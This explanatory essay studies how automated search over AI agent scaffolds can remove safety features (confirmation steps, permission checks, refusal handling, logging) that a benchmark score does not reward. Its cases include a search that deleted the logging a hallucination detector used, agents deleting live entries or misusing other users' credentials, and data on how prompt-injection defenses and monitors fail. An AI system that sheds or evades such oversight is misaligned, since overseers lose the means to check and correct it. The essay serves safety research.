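# How Benchmark-Driven Search Over Agent Scaffolds Can Remove Safety Features the Score Does Not Reward

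## Scaffolds, automated search over them, and what the score leaves out

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To turn it into an agent that can open files, call services and work through many steps, developers wrap it in code and instructions called a scaffold, or a harness in most papers from 2026. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among the harness's parts the tools the model can call, its memory, the sandbox it runs in and the loop that feeds results back to it. It also lists validators, permission boundaries and telemetry, which records what the agent did.

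People used to write scaffolds entirely by hand. Now a program can change a scaffold, run the new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and keep the versions that score higher. The potential gain is large. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark between different scaffolds around the same model.

Some parts of a scaffold exist to prevent or reveal harm, and they tend to hinder the agent. A benchmark that counts solved tasks doesn't reward preventing accidents, so a search that keeps whatever scores higher may remove these safety features even though nobody asked for that. How often this happens is an empirical question.

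### An agent that deletes things

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) built a small agent that handles tickets for clearing out stale cache entries (old temporary copies of data) or stale locks (markers that reserve a resource for somebody) in a simulated operations service. The scaffold gives the model the ticket, some notes, a way to act on the service, a budget of three or four steps, and four written rules. CONFIRM requires it to ask an entry's owner before deleting. Judging by their names, SCOPE limits it to the entries the ticket covers, LEASTPRIV limits it to the fewest rights the job needs, and DRYRUN has it rehearse a deletion first. Some tickets contain a trap, in which the notes suggest using a wildcard (a pattern that matches many entries at once) or admin rights, and either would also delete an entry still in use.

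Their other agent handles accounts and has notes that hold login credentials for several apps. In the trap tasks, the note for the app it needs (Amazon, Gmail or Venmo) contains another user's working credential. AUTH names the owner of each note, VERIFY lets the agent use a credential only if it matches the requester's own, PROFILE has it check the account after login, and CAUTION allows only the requester's credentials.

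Four kinds of safety feature matter most here, and these agents have examples of three. With a confirmation step, the agent asks a person before taking an action that is hard to undo. That catches a misread instruction or, in the clean-up case, a misleading note, because the owner of the live entry can say no. Permission checks limit which accounts, files or commands the agent can use, whatever it decides to do, so that a mistake does less damage. LEASTPRIV and VERIFY are permission checks.

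Refusal handling covers the rules about which requests to turn down and the code that runs when the model declines. That code can pass the refusal on to the user, or it can rephrase the request and retry until the model complies. CAUTION is close to a refusal rule because it is meant to stop the agent from doing harm that someone has requested or that the materials it is working with might lead it to do.

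Unlike the other safety features, logging helps only after the agent has acted. A log lets a person or monitoring program find out what the agent did, undo it if possible, and notice when the agent's reports don't match its actions.

On a benchmark that counts completed tasks, all four safety features add almost nothing to the score, and some can lower it. A confirmation question uses up a step, and the agent may fail the task if the benchmark has nobody to answer. A permission check sometimes blocks the quickest route. A refusal normally counts as a failure. A log at most uses a few extra tokens.

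### The search loop

An automated search over scaffolds, or design search, runs roughly like this:

1. A proposer, usually a language model itself, reads the current scaffold (the parent), often together with records of its past runs, and writes a changed version (the child). For the clean-up agent it might notice that runs keep hitting the step limit, and shorten the DRYRUN rule.
2. The loop runs the child, and often the parent too, on a batch of tasks. So and colleagues mostly used batches of 40, with a one-in-ten chance that any given task held a trap.
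3. A scoring function turns each run into a number, and the average over the batch is the score.
4. An acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether the child replaces the parent, compares the two. The simplest gate, which So and colleagues call greedy, takes the child if it solves more of the batch than the parent did. Stricter gates demand a statistically significant gain, or audit the runs for harm as well.
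5. An accepted child becomes the next parent, and the loop starts again.

The model stays fixed throughout the search. Lee and colleagues and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of where the gains from such searches come from, both define the goal as finding the scaffold H that maximizes the expected score E[r(τ, x)]. Here x is a task, τ is the full record of what the model does on that task inside H, and r is the scoring function. Everything people want from the agent has to be included in r. If the clean-up agent deletes an entry that somebody still needed, the score drops only if whoever wrote r thought to count such deletions.

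Careful researchers finish by testing the scaffold on held-out tasks that the search never used. This guards against a scaffold that is overfit to its benchmark. It doesn't help with what the score leaves out, because the held-out tasks normally use the same scoring function.

### Four searches

The earliest of the four systems that come up most often is now mainly of historical interest. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named the field, ADAS for short, and introduced an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. A "meta agent" (GPT-4 in their experiments) writes each new agent as a Python function, on top of a basic framework of under 100 lines, and reviews its draft twice to make sure the idea is new. The agent then runs on validation tasks, and if the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agent goes into an archive with its score,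 good or bad, so there is no acceptance gate in the strict sense. The meta agent consults this archive before writing the next agent. The search still favors high scores because the meta agent is instructed to maximize a performance number and the researchers take the top scorers at the end of the run.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate meta agent and has a coding agent edit its own code. The first agent had a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the loop samples a parent from an archive, giving better odds to agents with high scores and to agents with few children. The parent reads its own benchmark logs, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own codebase. The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. It can score below its parent and still have children,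 and the lineage of the best agent on one benchmark includes two such drops. Selection therefore happens when the loop chooses parents and the final winner. This is looser than accepting only children that outscore their parents, but it still favors high scores.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower reach because it rewrites prompts and leaves tools, control flow and model weights alone. It can't remove a permission check written in code, but it can remove a sentence in a prompt that tells the agent to ask the owner first. The loop takes a candidate from a pool, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and collects the traces along with written feedback such as compiler errors. A reflection model then rewrites one of the prompts. The new candidate joins the pool only if its average score on that batch beats its parent's, and it then runs on a larger validation set. Future parents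 come from the candidates that hold the best score on at least one task, which keeps some variety in the pool.

Meta-Harness leaves far more to the proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues store the source code, scores and run traces of every earlier scaffold in folders, which the proposer searches with terminal commands. In their most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. No rule determines which earlier scaffold it starts from, and a new scaffold only has to pass an interface check before the loop scores and stores it. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 iterations. The search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on every objective.

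### What they score

| System | Tasks in the search | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search (ADAS) | Visual puzzles; questions in reading, math, science and general knowledge | Accuracy; for reading, F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python projects) and Polyglot (coding exercises in several languages) | Share of tasks solved |
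| GEPA | Two math sets, multi-step questions, fact verification, instruction following, privacy-aware delegation | Each benchmark's own metric |
| Meta-Harness | Text classification, olympiad math, TerminalBench-2 (long command-line tasks) | Accuracy or pass rate; for classification also the number of context tokens |

In defining the field, the ADAS paper by Hu and colleagues lists performance, cost, latency and safety as objectives that an evaluation function might measure. They acknowledge that their experiments optimized only performance, and they leave multi-objective search to future work. All the tasks were single-step questions, and the agents had no files to delete or accounts to misuse, so the runs provide no evidence either way about confirmation steps or permission checks. The project's safety measures, containers for the generated code and manual inspection, applied to the search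 process and were not part of the agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine began by solving 20% of its SWE-bench tasks and ended at half of them; on the full Polyglot set its share roughly doubled, to 30.7%. Neither benchmark measures safety, and Zhang and colleagues saw the problem: if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, they wrote, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". (In a side experiment on hallucination, their system removed the logging that the hallucination detector relied on.)

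GEPA has the one exception in the table, the privacy benchmark PUPA. PUPA tests whether a system can hand work to an outside model without giving away private details, so its score partly measures protective behavior. GEPA raised the score from 80.82 to 91.85 with the small model Qwen3 8B. So a search of this type raises what the benchmark measures and has no built-in tendency against protective behavior.

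Two features of the Meta-Harness set-up, however, work against safety features. Every safety instruction in the prompt uses context tokens, so where the search also tries to minimize tokens, the instruction counts slightly against the scaffold even if accuracy doesn't change. TerminalBench-2 also requires fully autonomous execution, so no one is available to respond to a confirmation step. Lee and colleagues audited the scaffolds from that benchmark by hand and with pattern searches, but they were looking for leaked task-specific strings, not missing safeguards.

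Later systems have mostly widened what the search can edit. *HERO* (2026) used Meta-Harness as a comparison method, with GPT-5 proposing changes to prompts, memory, control flow and the agent's checks on its own work. The search kept the original scaffold only when no candidate scored better. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) combines scaffold edits and task solving in a single action space, also trains the model's weights, and can repair the evaluation code. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can even modify the procedure that makes the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, did not allow changes to its archive rules or parent selection.

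### The alignment tax and the claim

The cost in this argument has an older name, the "alignment tax." Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the term in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020). It refers to the cost of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. The tax exists wherever making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants conflicts to some degree with making it as competent as possible. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry gives the talk as the first recorded use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in a 2017 essay that alignment adds significant development time to an advanced AI.

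Later writers split the tax into lost performance, extra development effort and delay before deployment. The score in a design search captures the lost performance and, if it includes tokens or time, some of the running cost. Christiano asked how to make the tax small enough that people would accept it, and people can have reasons to accept it, such as conscience, the law or fear of a scandal. A gate that compares two success rates counts the lost performance but does not count any of those reasons.

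The claim is that a design search will tend to remove a safety feature if the search can edit the feature, removing it raises the score or leaves it unchanged, and the score does not count the harm the feature prevents.

Search over scaffolds does not always remove safeguards and checks. The sandbox and time limits around the Darwin Gödel Machine were outside the code that the agents could edit, so the search could not remove them. The same search added a step in which a second model compares several attempted solutions and picks the best one, and a check like that stays because it helps solve tasks. In PUPA, the score includes privacy, so a prompt that drops a privacy rule should lose points.

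The middle condition also covers two different situations. If a confirmation step reduces the number of solved tasks, a gate that rewards solved tasks will consistently favor removing it. If a log has no effect on that number, the gate does not consistently favor removing it, and the log disappears only if the proposer happens to cut it and the child happens to score well on the batch. In both cases the proposer has to write the deletion first, because the gate only filters what the proposer offers. The argument would therefore not apply to a system whose proposer never touches safety text, and it would apply more strongly to one whose proposer is told to make the scaffold cheaper.

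In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of the wider field, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into their formal model of an update. One term scores how useful a candidate change looks under the current evaluator, and a separate term represents the evidence that the change is safe and authorized. They argue that a high usefulness score does not authorize keeping the change and reusing it widely. They describe selecting on usefulness alone as one possible way for an agent to drift away from safety, but do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

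## Why selection would remove a costly feature that earns no score

Whether a search removes a safety feature depends on how often the proposer deletes it and how often the gate accepts the deletion. The proposer's deletion rate is hard to predict from first principles, but the gate's acceptance rate is mostly a matter of statistics, and So and colleagues give a short formula for it.

### The chance that a gate accepts a deletion

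Suppose the proposer deletes one safety feature and changes nothing else, and the loop runs parent and child on the same n tasks. On each task the difference between them is +1 if only the child solves it, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 if they agree. Let g be the average of this difference, which is the true gain in task success from deleting the feature, and let σ be its standard deviation. Over a batch, the child's lead averages ng and has a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing one by the other gives

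z = g√n / σ

which is the real gain measured in units of noise.

A greedy gate accepts the child whenever its lead is above zero. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve, that happens with probability

P(greedy) ≈ Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. A stricter gate accepts only a lead too large to put down to luck. It requires the lead to exceed z_α standard deviations, where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so

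P(significance) ≈ Φ(z − z_α).

Neither formula includes harm. The gain g averages over trap tasks and ordinary tasks, but trap tasks affect it only through task success. A run of the clean-up agent succeeds if it deletes every entry the ticket asks for, even if its wildcard also deletes an entry that another service still needs.

Both formulas give values that are somewhat too high. A greedy gate rejects ties, which So and colleagues correct for by subtracting 1/(2σ√n) from z. Their significance gate uses McNemar's exact test, which counts only the tasks where parent and child differ. The test computes the probability that fair coin flips would split those tasks at least as unevenly in the child's favor, and the gate accepts the child if that probability is 5% or less. On small batches this test is stricter than the bell curve suggests.

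### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up but plausible numbers, that an agent has a tight step limit and its confirmation step is removed. The agent now solves 15% of all tasks that it used to fail and fails 5% that it used to solve, perhaps because the owner's reply sometimes contained a useful hint. Results on the other 80% don't change. Then g = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and σ = √(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.44.

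With 40 tasks in the batch, z is about 1.45. The greedy gate accepts the deletion with probability about 0.93 (0.90 after correcting for ties), and the significance gate accepts it with probability about 0.42. With 120 tasks, z rises to about 2.5, and the significance gate accepts the deletion with probability about 0.81.

A typical batch makes the difference easier to see. Out of 40 tasks, one would expect the child to win about six and lose about two. Fair coins split eight flips at least that unevenly 14% of the time, so McNemar's test turns the child down. Out of 120 tasks one would expect 18 wins and 6 losses, which fair coins match or beat about 1% of the time, and the child gets in. The underlying effect of the deletion is identical in both cases. (Working through every possible batch of 40 gives the exact test an acceptance rate of about 0.26, well below the formula's 0.42. So and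 colleagues also found that the formula overstates acceptance at this batch size.)

Suppose the proposer suggests this deletion in a quarter of generations, as it would if it picked one of four rules at random each time. If the gate accepts the deletion with probability P, the feature survives one generation with probability 1 − 0.25P and eight generations, the usual length of So and colleagues' loops, with probability (1 − 0.25P)^8. With batches of 40, the confirmation step's probability of surviving eight generations is about 0.12 under the greedy gate and 0.41 under the significance gate.

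A log that has no effect on the agent's work is the opposite case. Deleting it changes results only through run-to-run randomness, so g = 0 and z = 0 at any batch size. The greedy gate then accepts the deletion about half the time, and the significance gate accepts it at most 5% of the time. The probability that the log survives eight generations is about 0.34 under the greedy gate and 0.90 under the significance gate.

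| Deleted feature | Tasks in batch | Greedy gate accepts | Significance gate accepts | Survives 8 generations, greedy | Survives 8 generations, significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 points of success | 40 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Costs 10 points of success | 120 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Free | any | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Adds 10 points of success | 40 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

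The figures in the table come from the simple formulas and assume a deletion attempt in a quarter of generations. The real rates are lower for features that don't affect the score. When So and colleagues compared scaffolds with exact copies of themselves, the greedy gate accepted 40% of the copies and the significance gate accepted 1.3%. If runs were perfectly repeatable, every copy would score the same as its original, and both gates would reject it.

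### Drift and selection

The confirmation step disappears because deleting it produces a real gain, while the log disappears by chance. The first case is what So and colleagues call selection (z well above 0), and the second is what they call drift (z near 0). They count a deletion as selection when z is at least 1.645. They drew this distinction partly because the selection effect they had predicted in the credential agent failed to replicate, and they worked out the drift explanation afterwards.

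The terms come from population genetics. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Motoo Kimura compared the hemoglobins of various mammals to estimate how fast their genes had changed. He argued that the rate was so high that many of the mutations must have been neutral, meaning they spread by chance without helping or hurting the animal. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended the idea to slightly harmful mutations. Whether these spread depends on the size of the population, because chance matters more in a small one.

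Geneticists summarize this with the product of the effective population size Ne and the selection coefficient s, which is how much a mutation helps or hurts. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, a paper on bacteria that live inside other organisms, selection decides the outcome when this product is far above 10 in absolute value. Mutations behave as neutral when it is far below 1, and in between both forces matter. In a design search, z does the job of this product and the batch size does the job of the population size. (The scaling differs, since z grows with the square root of the batch.)

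Geneticists usually regard a large population as protective because it purges slightly harmful mutations. But in a design search, the score is the only measure of fitness, so a safety feature that lowers the score is treated like a harmful mutation. A larger batch therefore removes the safety feature more reliably.

Requiring statistical significance greatly slows drift, but it protects less over a long run because every generation gives a deletion another chance to pass by luck. For the credential agent, where every deletion is close to neutral, So and colleagues chained their estimated acceptance rates to project how likely the scaffold was to reach a state in which the agent misuses credentials in more than 5% of trap tasks. Under the greedy gate, the probability was 63% by generation 8. Under the significance gate, it was 0.3% by generation 8, 19% by generation 64 and 77% by generation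 200.

Some tests control the error rate however long the loop runs. One, called alpha-spending, divides a single 5% allowance for false alarms among all the generations. In a separate set of simulations, this cut the credential agent's risk at generation 200 from 79% to roughly zero. In the clean-up agent with three steps, where the safeguards lower the success rate, the risk fell only from 84% to 60%. Alpha-spending also made the gate nearly useless for its main purpose. By generation 64, it accepted an improvement of 28 percentage points only 4% of the time.

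### Why a larger batch admits cheaper deletions

The significance gate accepts a deletion about half the time when z equals z_α. Solving for g gives the size of gain at which that happens:

g* = z_α σ / √n

With σ at 0.44, g* is about 0.16 for a batch of 20, 0.11 for 40, 0.07 for 120 and 0.02 for 1,000. A confirmation step that lowers success by five points would probably survive a proposed deletion with 40 tasks in the batch, but probably not with 1,000. The larger batch makes the gate better at detecting small real gains, including the gain from deleting the step.

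So and colleagues' simulator makes the same prediction from measured task outcomes. Before running any loops at the different batch sizes, they used it to estimate how far the confirmation rule would have to lower the success rate for eight generations to be more likely than not to leave the clean-up agent unprotected. The estimates were 20 points for batches of 20, 9 for batches of 40 and 3 for batches of 120. The threshold falls faster than 1/√n at first because McNemar's test can't accept a child until it passes at least five tasks that the parent fails. With fewer than five, even if the child loses none, the improvement could too easily be luck.

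A larger batch is normally the careful choice when designing a search, because it lets fewer worthless edits through and protects features that help the score. But under a greedy gate, it doesn't protect a log that has no effect on the score. At any batch size, such a log has an even chance of surviving an edit that removes it, or slightly better when ties are possible, and a costly safety feature is less likely to survive.

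A search that also minimizes tokens is even more likely to remove written rules, because deleting one always shortens the prompt, and prompt lengths can be compared with almost no noise. On a Pareto frontier such as the one Meta-Harness returns for classification, a shorter scaffold dominates a longer one whenever its measured accuracy is at least as high. A rule that doesn't affect accuracy therefore still counts against a scaffold because it adds tokens.

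### Two older results

Economists studied this problem in pay schemes long before anyone automated agent design. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could reward measured output. In one example, a home remodeling contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and qualities the owner can't measure, such as courtesy or attention to detail. The owner pays αx + β, where x is a noisy measure of timeliness, β is a fixed fee and α is the strength of the bonus. The burden on the contractor depends only on his total attention, regardless of how he divides it.

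However small the bonus, the contractor does best by spending every hour on the measured task, because an hour of courtesy takes just as much effort and earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some unmeasured effort, and they conclude that the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The fixed wage works because they also assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

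A design search that counts only solved tasks is like a contractor paid only by bonus, with the agent's steps and context in place of the contractor's hours. The clean-up agent has a limit of three steps, so each step it uses to ask the owner leaves one fewer for clearing entries. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage with no bonus, isn't available here because the search needs a score to guide it.

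Their assumptions also show where the comparison fails. The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same hours. If work on one task makes another easier, they find that a stronger bonus becomes more desirable, because the two kinds of effort rise together. Competition can also disappear when there is slack. With a limit of four steps, the clean-up agent's rules did not hurt the performance of So and colleagues' main model, DeepSeek, in their calibration runs.

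Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about AI systems with incomplete objectives. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world but gives an optimizer a proxy objective that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on one limited resource, so once it runs out, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

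In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy score, so the optimization would not have settled. They call this result unsurprising and point out that it may not even be a bad outcome.

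Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum. In one of their examples, a recommendation system optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then falls as the optimizer sacrifices more and more of what the proxy omits.

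Their first theorem describes well what happens to a confirmation step in an agent that is short of steps. The floor in this case is an agent that never asks for confirmation. The harm this could do depends on what the agent has access to. An agent that clears stale cache entries might delete a few live ones, while an agent with administrator rights over a production system could do far more damage.

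The theorems also assume that the optimizer eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score, and that every attribute uses some of the shared resource. Real searches run for a few dozen rounds and often get stuck, so they may never come close to that score. The theorems also do not cover a log that uses none of the resource. Such a log could be lost only through drift, which the theorems do not model.

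### A tax that the developer doesn't get to choose

Christiano described the alignment tax as something that people might be persuaded to accept. A developer can see that a scaffold that asks before deleting files solves ten points fewer tasks, and ship it anyway. In a design search, nobody makes that decision. When the proposer suggests dropping the confirmation step, the greedy gate in the example accepts the change 93% of the time. A lineage of scaffolds that keeps accepting the lower score is replaced by one that doesn't.

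Removing the confirmation step is also hard to reverse. A child that restores it has g = −0.10. With a batch of 40, the greedy gate would accept that child about 7% of the time, and the significance gate about one time in a thousand. So even a proposer that suggested adding the step as often as removing it would mostly end up without it. If a log doesn't affect the score, the greedy gate is as likely to accept its return as its removal. But a proposer looking for a higher score has little reason to suggest adding the log back.

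Searches that keep an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, weaken this effect because they can still build new scaffolds from one with the confirmation step after better scorers appear. But the researchers still take a top scorer at the end. If two finalists differ only in the confirmation step, the formula for the greedy gate applies again, with n now the number of tasks in the final evaluation. With 1,000 tasks and the same σ, if the step lowered the expected score by only three points, the scaffold that has it would lose the comparison about 98% of the time.

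Selection acts only on the part of the tax that lowers the score. Extra development time, which was Yudkowsky's concern, doesn't count against a feature that someone has already written. The developer can still accept the tax outside the loop by choosing an older scaffold or restoring the feature before deployment. This requires noticing that the feature is gone, which a rising score doesn't show. Checking the final scaffold for harm may not reveal the loss either, if another safeguard prevents the same harm.

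### Where the argument may fail

The argument has four weak points, and the most obvious concerns the proposer. In the formula for survival, the chance that the proposer offers a deletion matters as much as the chance that the gate accepts it. In tests by So and colleagues, DeepSeek suggested edits to the credential agent, and a model judge flagged those that weakened a safeguard. The judge flagged none of 40 edits when DeepSeek could only add tips, 8 of 50 when it rewrote whole texts, and 12 of 50 when it was told to make the scaffold cheaper. No edit weakened AUTH, the rule that names the owner of each note.

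The flags are rough. So and colleagues checked three per method by hand and confirmed all three for the cheaper-scaffold instruction but only one for full rewrites. They also found that proposers that write freely seldom delete a rule. More often they loosen its check, for example by having the agent verify an account only when it already has doubts.

If the proposer suggests deleting the example's confirmation step once in 50 generations, the step has a probability of about 0.86 of surviving eight generations under the greedy gate, and 0.02 of surviving 200. A low proposal rate therefore protects the step well in a short search but poorly in a long one, unless the rate is zero.

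Some safety features raise the score. A check that stops the agent from logging in with the wrong account may also keep it from failing the task. For such a feature g is negative, and the effects of selection reverse. In the last row of the table, the gates protect the feature, and larger batches protect it better. This is the favorable version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's case in which one kind of work makes another easier. How many real safety features raise the score is an empirical question, and a feature that raises it can start to lower it, or the reverse, when the step limit or the model changes.

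Stopping early helps too. In the example, the confirmation step has a 59% chance of surviving two generations under the greedy gate and about a 0.5% chance of surviving 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support for running a short search. They prove that a small amount of optimization makes the person better off if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that point and the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers the attributes missing from the proxy only to raise those in it. When the proxy stops covering what matters most, the person should change it or switch the optimizer off.

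A greedy gate that drifts is not efficient in this sense, because it can delete a log without gaining anything. Without efficiency, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case is an optimizer that gives up a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Real gates are far less harmful than that. Still, stopping early protects against selection better than against drift, since a greedy gate can remove a feature that has no effect on the score in the first generation.

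Finally, the model may behave safely without the feature. So et al. tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests. They deleted the sentences in the retail policy that required the agent to check the customer's identity and to ask for confirmation before changing anything. DeepSeek's score and violation rate changed by at most 0.05. Without the confirmation sentence, it still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes, and the tools enforced the identity check. On AgentDojo, a test of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, four attacks succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs with no safeguards. In a simulation with private records, the agent leaked nothing in 72 runs.

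In cases like these the search may well delete the rule. The formulas still describe what the gate will do, since a rule that the model follows anyway has a z close to zero and disappears by drift, if at all. But losing the rule does no harm until someone puts a model with different habits into the same scaffold.

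## What safety features cost on a benchmark

Researchers can measure how a safety feature affects the score by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Published comparisons show that the effect varies. On one benchmark with one model, one defense lowered the share of solved tasks by 25 points, another barely changed it, and a third raised it by nearly 16 points.

Safety features lose points in four main ways, and in each case something about the benchmark helps determine the size of the loss.

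| What happens | Features affected | When it costs little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The feature uses steps or tokens from a limited budget | Confirmation steps; any written rule | The budget has room to spare |
| The agent asks a question and nobody answers | Confirmation steps | A simulated user replies |
| A check stops an action that the task needs | Permission checks | The check allows everything the task needs |
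| The agent declines a task or part of it | Refusal handling | The score gives credit for a correct refusal |

### Confirmation steps

In the clean-up agent that So and colleagues built, the safeguards lowered the benchmark score a lot when the agent was limited to three steps, but barely lowered it with four. So and colleagues then used the four-step limit and controlled how much the confirmation rule lowered the score by having the simulated owner ignore the agent's question on 2, 5, 9 or 19 of the 60 ordinary tickets. In calibration runs, the agent with all its safeguards failed exactly as many tickets as had an owner who didn't answer, while the agent without the confirmation rule failed none.

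A benchmark's designer chooses that share, often without thinking of it as a safety decision. On τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions, while on TerminalBench-2 nobody answers them.

Some evaluations run agents without confirmation prompts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents unattended to study the effect of written rules, and turned off their permission prompts with command-line flags such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A search that runs its agents this way has removed the prompts before it starts, so its scores don't measure how much the prompts lower performance or what they prevent.

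The τ²-bench experiment by So and colleagues comes closest to testing an agent with and without confirmation on a public benchmark. Deleting the confirmation sentence barely changed the score, but the agent kept asking for confirmation anyway, so the experiment didn't measure how asking affects the score. Nobody appears to have published a test that stops an agent from asking on a standard benchmark and reports how the score changes.

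*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 375 tasks in business applications. The tasks came with 3,057 rules in total, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. On average the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% while obeying every rule. This gap does not measure how much safety features lower a benchmark score.

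The gap shows that about 38% of the completed tasks involved breaking a rule. It doesn't show how many more tasks the agents would have completed without seeing the rules, because they saw them at every step of every run. Levy and colleagues also recalculated the results with one category of rule omitted at a time, but this changed only the scoring, not the runs.

Raw completion on the benchmark hardly varied with the number of rules attached to a task (a rank correlation of −0.14), while completion with every rule obeyed fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The comparison is loose because tasks with many rules also differ from tasks with few in other ways, but it suggests that extra rules in the prompt did little to lower raw completion, partly because the agents often broke them. The simulated user also approved every request for confirmation, so an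 agent that asked lost only a step.

### Permission checks

AgentDojo, which tests agents with hidden instructions in email, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks, has the best data on checks that block actions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) recomputed the results of the benchmark's built-in defenses on 76 tasks, using published logs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

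| Defense | Tasks solved with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Put special markers around tool results | 69.7% | 40.2% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 82.9% | 25.4% |
| Stop the agent if a detector finds an injected instruction | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Have a model choose the necessary tools in advance | 69.7% | 6.5% |

The last defense, the tool filter, is a permission check, and it did not measurably lower the benchmark score. The detector blocks attacks by aborting the whole run, so a single false alarm makes the agent fail the task. A search that scored its candidates on the attack-free tasks would probably drop the detector and keep the repeated request, although the detector stops far more attacks.

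With only 76 tasks, the 95% intervals extend about ten points either way, and only the detector's interval does not overlap the undefended agent's. Small samples can even reverse the measured effect of a safeguard. In So and colleagues' credential agent, the four safeguards together lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 10 and 12 points on two sets of tasks and raised it by 5 points on a third.

Detectors also lowered task success in other tests of GPT-4o models on AgentDojo. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), attributed the detector's low success rate to false positives, and found that some of the other defenses raised success. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), detectors again lost many tasks to false positives, while a filter that removes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue lost only about 2%. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which compared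 defenses during attacks, the undefended agent solved 61% of tasks, the agent with the detector 32%, and the agent with the repeated request 70%.

Shavit's own system shows how a permission check can interfere with legitimate tasks. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and writes a plan that lists the tools the task needs, some of the allowed argument values and sometimes the order in which to call the tools. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan. When Shavit replayed the logged runs through these checks, enforcing only the list of tools would have blocked a call in 16.2% of attack-free tasks, mostly because the plan had left out a tool that the task needed. Enforcing the argument values and the order too would have blocked a call in 31.1%.

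Shavit then exempted 44 tools that only read the user's own data, such as a calendar search. For the version that checks tools and arguments, the share of blocked tasks fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, while the share of attacks that reached a harmful action stayed at 4.3%. Almost half of the tasks blocked by that version had been blocked because it checked lookups that could do no damage by themselves.

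As Shavit points out, these figures probably overstate how much the safety features lower the score, because the replay counts every blocked task as a failure, while a live agent might find another way to finish. Agents running live with the tool filter, which works much like Shavit's list of tools, solved 69.7% of tasks, compared with 60.1% for the list in the replay.

Safety checks of the same kind can interfere with legitimate work to very different degrees. In *Parallax* (2026), an action checker blocked none of 50 legitimate developer actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 in its strictest. Fourteen of those 18 errors came from a classifier trained on injected text rather than agent actions. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffolds that use a second model to monitor the agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with relatively open-ended tasks, the agent completed 92.5%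 of tasks with no monitor. It completed 58.2% with a monitoring scaffold that GPT-5.4 designed in one attempt and 93.4% with one from Claude Opus 4.7. A scaffold from an automated search that scored safety and task success together reached 93.7%.

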